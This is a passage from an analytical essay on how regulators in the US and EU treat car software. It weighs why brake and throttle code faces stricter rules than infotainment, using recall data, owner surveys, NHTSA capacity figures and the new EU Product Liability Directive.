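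A civil jury decides which side's account is more probable, based on the witnesses it hears. The jury found Toyota liable for this crash, but its verdict doesn't establish the cause with the confidence an engineer would want, and it provides little evidence about the other 3,000 or so complaints.

#### What the case shows about ISO 26262

*Software is infrastructure* (2025) criticizes Toyota's development practices for not following ISO 26262, among other standards. But ISO first published that standard in November 2011, six years after the 2005 model year. Toyota couldn't have followed it, so we can't learn from the case whether following it prevents such faults.

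Toyota did have other guidance before 2005, including the MISRA C coding rules and the industrial standard IEC 61508. Barr counted more than 80,000 violations of MISRA C in the Camry's software, and found that Toyota's own coding standard included only 11 MISRA C rules. The software also had more than 11,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change, and 67 functions that count as untestable on the usual measure of complexity.

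Still, the design faults matter more than the 80,000 violations, since a violation is not necessarily a defect. If Barr was right, the fail-safes stopped along with the function they were meant to guard. ISO 26262 now requires engineers to look for this kind of common cause. The standard would have required Toyota to ask the right questions, but its engineers might still have got the answers wrong, as they did with the stack calculation.

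### Infotainment problems are far more common

Most infotainment bugs never lead to a recall, so the best figures come from surveys of owners. The market research company JD Power (2026) surveyed 78,514 buyers and lessees of new 2026 models, who reported 175 problems per 100 vehicles in the first 90 days, down from 192 a year earlier. Nine of the ten categories improved, but infotainment got worse. It had 44.4 problems per 100 vehicles in mass-market brands and 38.3 in premium ones, about a quarter of the total.

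Older cars do worse. JD Power's *Vehicle Software Updates Become More Routine, but Fall Short on Perceived Benefit* (2026) surveyed 33,268 owners of three-year-old cars, who reported 204 problems per 100 vehicles. Infotainment accounted for 56.7 of these and the exterior, the next worst category, for 27.5. The most common single problem was connecting a phone through Android Auto or Apple CarPlay. Updates didn't seem to help much. Of the owners who had received one in the past year, 27 percent thought it had improved the car and 58 percent noticed no difference.

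A separate JD Power study of car multimedia systems found 42.4 problems per 100 vehicles, and the five most common problems of any kind all involved multimedia (Just Auto, 2026).

If the rate for new cars held for all of the roughly 16 million sold in the United States each year, owners would have about seven million infotainment problems in their first three months. Not all of these are software defects. Owners also report confusing menus, and a failed connection may be the phone's fault. Still, infotainment gives owners more trouble than any other part of the car, and a company that tested its braking software no more thoroughly than its infotainment would probably hurt people.

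### Can recall counts show whether stricter development works?

Owners often have trouble with infotainment but rarely notice a fault in brake software. The strict methods used for brake code may explain the difference, but so could other factors.

Infotainment systems have more bugs than brake controllers partly because they have more code. Suppose a brake controller has 300,000 lines and an infotainment system has 30 million. If both had the same number of bugs per line, the infotainment system would have 100 times as many, even if the methods of ISO 26262 did nothing to prevent bugs. Drivers also use the screen often, so they run into its bugs, while the code that handles a failed wheel sensor may never run in the life of the car. A fair comparison would need defects per line and failures per hour of use, but no carmaker publishes these figures for brakes or infotainment.

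Recall counts can't show how often dangerous bugs reach the road, because the law decides which problems lead to a recall. A bug that skips songs isn't in the recall record, however often it happens, but a blank rearview image is, because FMVSS 111 requires the image. A stricter rule adds recalls even if the software stays the same. Recalls for violations of safety standards rose from 90 in 2005 to 242 in 2025.

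The counts also depend on how hard people look for defects. NHTSA says it influenced 102 of the vehicle recalls in 2025, which covered 14.8 million vehicles, half the total. In 2022 it influenced 18, covering 3 million. That increase is too large to be explained by cars becoming more dangerous.

Recall counts can be misleading for a single company, because one that hides its defects would look better than one that reviews them honestly. In 2025 Ford led AutoSoftToday's list for both software recalls and repeat recalls, but in June 2026 it ranked highest among mass-market brands in JD Power's survey of new cars. Ford's recall count was probably high partly because the company was searching for old mistakes. In November 2024 it had agreed to a penalty of up to $165 million over late camera recalls, and to review its recalls of the previous three years.

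Counting recall campaigns also gives small and large recalls equal weight. In early 2026, a battery recall of 89 vehicles and Ford's recall of 4.4 million trucks and SUVs each had one entry on the list. Counting vehicles isn't much better, since a recalled car can have the fault and never fail because of it.

Owner complaints can't reliably measure the low failure rates that matter for brakes and throttles. NASA estimated that owners reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is one report in about 47 million hours of driving, or about twice the rate that ISO 26262 allows for random hardware failures at ASIL D. But the reports include cases of trapped floor mats and drivers pressing the wrong pedal, and some events probably go unreported, so complaints can't show whether the software's own failure rate is above or below that target.

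Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Carmakers could state in each recall report the ASIL of the faulty software, whether the mistake was in the requirements, the code or the installed version, and which test should have caught it. After a few years, researchers could compare ASIL D faults with QM ones and see which of the standard's methods let the most mistakes through.

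## Why are regulators stricter about brakes than about screens?

Recall records can't prove that strict development makes brake software safer, so the case for strictness depends on other arguments about who gets hurt, what a buyer can find out, what careful development costs, what the law lets an agency do, and how much work an agency can handle. Each argument is convincing for some of a car's software and weak for the rest.

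### Harm to people who didn't choose the car

A brake fault can kill a cyclist who had no say in which car the driver bought, while a frozen map mostly wastes some of the owner's time. A buyer can reasonably accept a buggy map in return for a lower price, but can't accept the risk of worse brakes on the cyclist's behalf. Without rules or lawsuits, the buyer and the carmaker could both be happy with a sale that puts other people at risk.

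The risk to people outside the car is a good explanation for why regulators are strict about brakes and steering. It can't be the whole reason for their strictness, because they are also strict about airbags, which protect people inside the car. A driver who usually travels alone takes most of the risk from a faulty airbag.

A child behind a reversing car didn't choose the car either, so by this argument the rearview image belongs with the brakes.

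### What a buyer can find out

Regulators are stricter about brakes partly because buyers can't check brake software themselves. A buyer can pair a phone, search for a street and try the menus at the dealer, but no test drive shows how the brake software reacts to a broken wheel sensor. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* reports wide agreement that software quality depends most on the development process, which buyers never see. The same reason explains the strictness about airbags, which most owners never see working.

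Competition can discourage carmakers from selling bad screens, but it does little to discourage bad brake code, because brake failures are rare and hard to trace to software. If the map freezes once in 30 hours of driving, a buyer has less than a 2 percent chance of seeing it during a half-hour test drive. But 100,000 owners who each drive an hour a day would see about 100,000 freezes a month, and their reviews would warn other buyers. If the brakes failed once in ten million hours, the same owners would have one failure about every 100 days, and the driver might blame ice on the road rather than the software.

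Market pressure improves infotainment slowly, though, since infotainment is still the worst category in JD Power's surveys. Buyers can also judge only the version in the showroom, which an update may replace a month later.

### The cost of strict development

There seems to be no well-founded published figure for how much an ASIL adds to the cost of software. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in ISO 26262, which gives an idea of the extra work but not of its cost, and carmakers don't normally publish their development budgets.

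A strict process adds to the cost of every software change, which matters more for a map updated monthly than for a brake controller that rarely changes. The nearest figure for that cost comes from aviation. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434 (2020)*, a paper on car cybersecurity, reports that changing one line of avionics code can cost on the order of millions of dollars, and uses the figure to argue for automating much of the work. The figure is a poor guide to cars, because ISO 26262 doesn't require a carmaker to have an authority recertify its code.

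Some invented numbers show how much the amount of code matters. Suppose ordinary code costs $20 a line and ASIL D code costs $100, and the maker sells five million cars:

| Software developed to ASIL D | Lines | Extra cost | Extra cost per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake controller | 300,000 | $24 million | $4.80 |
| Whole infotainment system | 30 million | $2.4 billion | $480 |
| Only the part that shows the rearview image | 100,000 | $8 million | $1.60 |

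Even if the real cost difference per line of code were a tenth of the estimate, few buyers would pay $48 for music that never stutters. But cost is a much weaker reason to hold the rearview camera's software to the same lower standard, provided the maker can separate it from the music software.

In exceptional cases, ISO 26262 lets a company skip the process for an existing part with a good enough record. This exemption is hardest to get where the process is most expensive, because the observed rate must be below one incident per billion hours at ASIL D, compared with one per million hours at ASIL A. By the 3/T rule, a million cars driven for an hour a day would need three days without an incident to show the ASIL A rate, and more than eight years to show the ASIL D rate.

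### What the law lets an agency do

Congress told NHTSA to protect people from unreasonable risk on the road. Morrison, in *Center for Automotive Research Management Briefing Seminars*, called the agency's authority over defects "very broad", since it covers any unreasonable safety risk, whether or not a federal standard mentions it. A radio that loses its saved stations creates no such risk, so the owner must rely on the warranty and on contract and consumer law.

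The mandate determines who may act, but it doesn't justify the division, because Congress could change it. Congress has given NHTSA several jobs that mostly protect people's money. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) lists fuel economy, bumpers, odometers and theft prevention among them. Odometers make a good comparison with infotainment. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes the modern odometer as essentially a computer and estimates that odometer fraud costs American buyers more than $1 billion a year. Turning back the mileage can also hide wear that makes a car unsafe, but the usual harm is that buyers overpay.

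Congress could give an agency similar power over infotainment that doesn't work. The best reason not to is that an owner can see a broken screen and complain, while a buyer can't tell that a mileage reading is false.

A safety mandate also doesn't guarantee up-to-date rules. The US standard for accelerators dates from the 1970s, when a cable opened the throttle. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main US association, notes that nearly all the vehicles covered by the standard now use sensors and electronics, and that NHTSA withdrew a proposal to revise the standard. The alliance considers the old mechanical requirements a burden without benefit. Someone worried by the Toyota trial might instead object that the standard wasn't written with throttle software in mind.

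### How much NHTSA can handle

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation would have little time left for brakes if it took up every infotainment problem. It reviews about 80,000 complaints a year and opened 98 investigations in 2023 and 2024 combined, or about one for every 1,600 complaints. JD Power's rate suggests that new-car owners have seven million infotainment problems in their first three months, nearly 90 times the number of complaints the office reviews in a year.

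NHTSA was already slow to investigate defects. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process (2023)*, a report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, found that 33 of the 35 investigations it examined had missed their deadlines.

| Stage | Target | Average, 2018–2019 sample | Average, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days | 296 days |
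| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 days | 307 days (one case) |

The newer cases look faster partly because half were still open when the auditors counted the days. The office's staff blamed limited resources, a large volume of correspondence, slow approvals, and extensions for manufacturers. The score that ranks problems by priority was missing from 41 percent of the office's records.

Hiring didn't lead to more investigations. The office's vehicle divisions and two supporting divisions grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021, while the number of new preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses fell from about 23 a year to 21. These counts probably understate their work, because makers often recall cars after talks with the office, before it opens an investigation.

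Since then the whole agency has shrunk. It had 554 employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* plans for the equivalent of 544 full-time employees, down from 590 in the 2026 budget because of a transfer of support staff to the Transportation Department. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in 2025 that the department had cut no safety-critical employees, according to Claims Journal (2025). The agency-wide totals don't show how many of the people who left had worked on defects, so they can't confirm or refute this. Funding for enforcement programs, excluding salaries, fell from $19.3 million in 2025 to $15.7 million in 2026.

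None of these figures shows how many investigators can analyze code. When NHTSA had to examine Toyota's throttle software, it asked NASA for help. In its 2026 budget request, NHTSA sought to expand its capacity to analyze software and manage over-the-air updates, so it presumably didn't think it had enough. The same request would have cut research on vehicle electronics and cybersecurity to $3.5 million, from $6 million in 2024.

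An agency with limited capacity has good reason to put brakes first, but its capacity is a poor guide to whether screens matter, because Congress decides how large the agency is.

### Screens distract drivers even when they work

The strongest argument against leniency toward screens is that they can take longer to use than buttons even when the software has no bugs. In 2022 the Swedish car magazine *Vi Bilägare* timed drivers doing four sets of simple tasks, such as turning on the seat heating and finding a radio station, at 110 km/h on an airfield. In a 2005 Volvo with buttons, the tasks took 10 seconds, and the car traveled 306 meters in that time. In the slowest of eleven newer cars, an MG with a touchscreen, they took almost 45 seconds and 1,372 meters.

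All About Industries reports that the German inspection company Dekra found a similar pattern when it compared a 2012 car with the 2022 version of the same model. Participants operated many functions much faster in the older car. Dekra blamed too many functions and the lack of tactile feedback on touchscreens. Both tests measured how long tasks took, but drivers look back at the road in between. Neither test measured how many crashes the screens cause.

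US limits on distraction are voluntary. NHTSA's 2013 guidelines recommend that drivers be able to complete a task with glances that mostly last no more than two seconds and add up to no more than 12 seconds. The carmakers' alliance, which published its own guidelines in 2012, considers both sets outdated. In its 2026 budget request, NHTSA planned to study how touchscreens, knobs and dials affect drivers' attention.

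Euro NCAP, a European program that gives new cars safety ratings, began scoring controls in 2026. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) offers 2.5 points for driving controls and 2.5 for comfort and infotainment controls. It defines a physical control as one that moves, that the driver can find by touch with little or no looking, and that gives feedback the driver can feel. A surface that doesn't move may also qualify if it meets the other conditions and always responds, even to cold, wet or gloved fingers.

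Euro NCAP gives carmakers only a small incentive to keep physical controls. Controls account for five of the 100 points for safe driving, and in 2026 a car needs only 60 percent of those points, according to Autocar India's *Euro NCAP to penalise cars without essential physical buttons from 2026*. A maker could put everything on a touchscreen, lose all five points and still have 95 available. Physical controls give drivers less reason to look at the screen, but a car can earn more points, up to 15, for a system that warns drivers who are distracted or using a phone, which includes detecting when they look at the infotainment screen.

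Distraction is a good reason to regulate how screens work, but not a reason for carmakers to write music apps with ASIL D methods, because a bug-free menu can still have too many levels. A test of how long drivers look away from the road would address distraction directly, and would suit the American preference for standards that a laboratory can check.

### Safety functions on the entertainment screen

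Screens also show the rearview image, the speed and warnings. Regulators can argue that they already judge software by its function, and the many camera recalls support this. But a recall comes after the sale, and a maker that rates the rearview image QM, meaning that ordinary quality management is enough, may have done little extra work on it beforehand.

The alliance wants NHTSA to let cameras and screens replace rearview mirrors, which the US standard doesn't allow. Engineers now have some reason to rate a blank rearview screen leniently, because the driver can check the mirrors. In a car without mirrors, the same fault could deserve a higher ASIL. If NHTSA grants the request, it should regulate those screens more strictly than today's.

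### Many small risks or one large one

A minor fault in millions of cars can do more harm than a rare deadly one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million cars are each driven for an hour a day. One bug makes the brakes fail once in 100 million hours of driving. Another slows the heater menu, so each driver looks at the screen for two extra seconds a day.

| | Brake bug | Menu bug |
|---|---|---|
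| Events a year | 37 | 3.65 billion |
| Chance that an event kills someone | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 million |
| Deaths a year | 3.7 | 7.3 |

In this example, the menu bug kills twice as many people as the brake bug. But that result depends on the figure of one in 500 million, which nobody has measured. At one in a billion, the two bugs would kill the same number of people, and at one in five billion, the brake bug would kill five times as many as the menu bug.

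A hazard analysis under ISO 26262 would probably miss the menu bug. Almost every driver can cope with a two-second glance, so engineers would rate each event QM (quality management), which is below the standard's safety levels. The rating would be the same however many cars had the system, because the standard tells engineers not to consider that number when they rate exposure.

Regulators do add up small risks when they write rules. Any one car is very unlikely to back over someone, but NHTSA required rearview cameras because backovers killed enough people across the whole fleet. It could regulate infotainment menus the same way if it had an estimate of their risk. Carmakers could help produce one, since many new cars already have cameras that watch the driver's eyes. Until someone collects that evidence, putting brakes first is reasonable because the link between a brake failure and a death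 is clear.

### What reformers want

Few of the groups involved want to treat all software alike. They disagree about narrower changes.

The alliance asks NHTSA to update its voluntary guidelines for screens and suggests drawing on recent European work. Euro NCAP uses a points system. Neither approach forces a carmaker to change a menu that takes drivers 40 seconds to get through. A binding limit would, but NHTSA would first have to do the research to support it.

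The Center for Auto Safety (2016), a consumer group, complained to NHTSA that established carmakers were neglecting their duty to report defects on time. It called stronger enforcement essential because the government has limited means of finding software defects by itself. Requiring a list of known bugs before sale, like those that aviation and medical device regulators can see, would go further than enforcing this existing duty.

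The alliance wants less reporting in at least one area. It doubts that the crash reports NHTSA collects on driver assistance help identify defects, and asks the agency to streamline them and explain what they are for. It is fair to ask about their purpose, but with fewer reports, an agency with limited resources would depend even more on what manufacturers choose to tell it.

ZF and Volkswagen supported having makers keep evidence that they follow standards such as ISO 26262, while the alliance and several carmakers opposed it. Morrison objects more generally to rules that prescribe how to build a car. One example in the speech is the headlight standard, which specifies tests at 12.8 volts, so a maker that wants to build a 48-volt car has to add a converter. A rule that named the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 could become outdated in the same way when the next edition comes out. But NHTSA could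 ask makers to show why their software is safe without prescribing methods.

The alliance also thinks that one of the strict rules, the automatic braking standard FMVSS 127, goes too far. It argues that the standard will cause aggressive and unpredictable braking, and it would prefer the limits in the industry's voluntary pledge or the UN regulation.

Musk and many Tesla owners want a different name for fixes by download, and NHTSA is considering more flexible owner notices for them. Letting makers fix a defect without reporting it would matter more than either change, because NHTSA would then have to discover the defect through owners' complaints, which may stop once the download has fixed the cars.

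### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU also pushes carmakers to be careful by making it easier for injured people to win compensation. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly includes software, whether the maker builds it into the car, sends it as a download or runs it on a server.

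As before, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but does have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For software this can be nearly impossible, as the Toyota trial showed, because restarting the engine may erase the evidence. The directive helps in several ways. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the maker fails to hand over evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose
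- the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the victim shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage

If a case is so technical that proving the defect or the link would be excessively difficult, the court must also presume it when the victim shows that it is likely. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

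Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes that defense if the defect came from software the maker controls, including an update it sent, or from its failure to provide an update the car needed to stay safe. If a 2028 update weakens the brakes of a car sold in 2027, the maker can't escape liability by showing that the brakes worked on delivery. The supplier that wrote the faulty code can be liable too.

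The directive applies the same rules to brakes and screens. It covers death, injury, damage to other property and the loss of private data, but not wasted time or the cost of the faulty part itself. A driver whose map freezes gets nothing under it, but the family of a child hurt because the rearview image was blank can claim under the same rules as the victim of a brake failure. The directive could also cover an ordinary infotainment bug if an update destroyed private files the owner had stored in the car.

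Compensation comes only after someone is hurt, and the right to claim usually ends ten years after the car went on the market, though many cars last longer. It is also unclear how the directive will apply to an update sent in 2027 to a car sold in 2024. The car was sold too early to be covered, but the update is itself a product placed on the market after the deadline.
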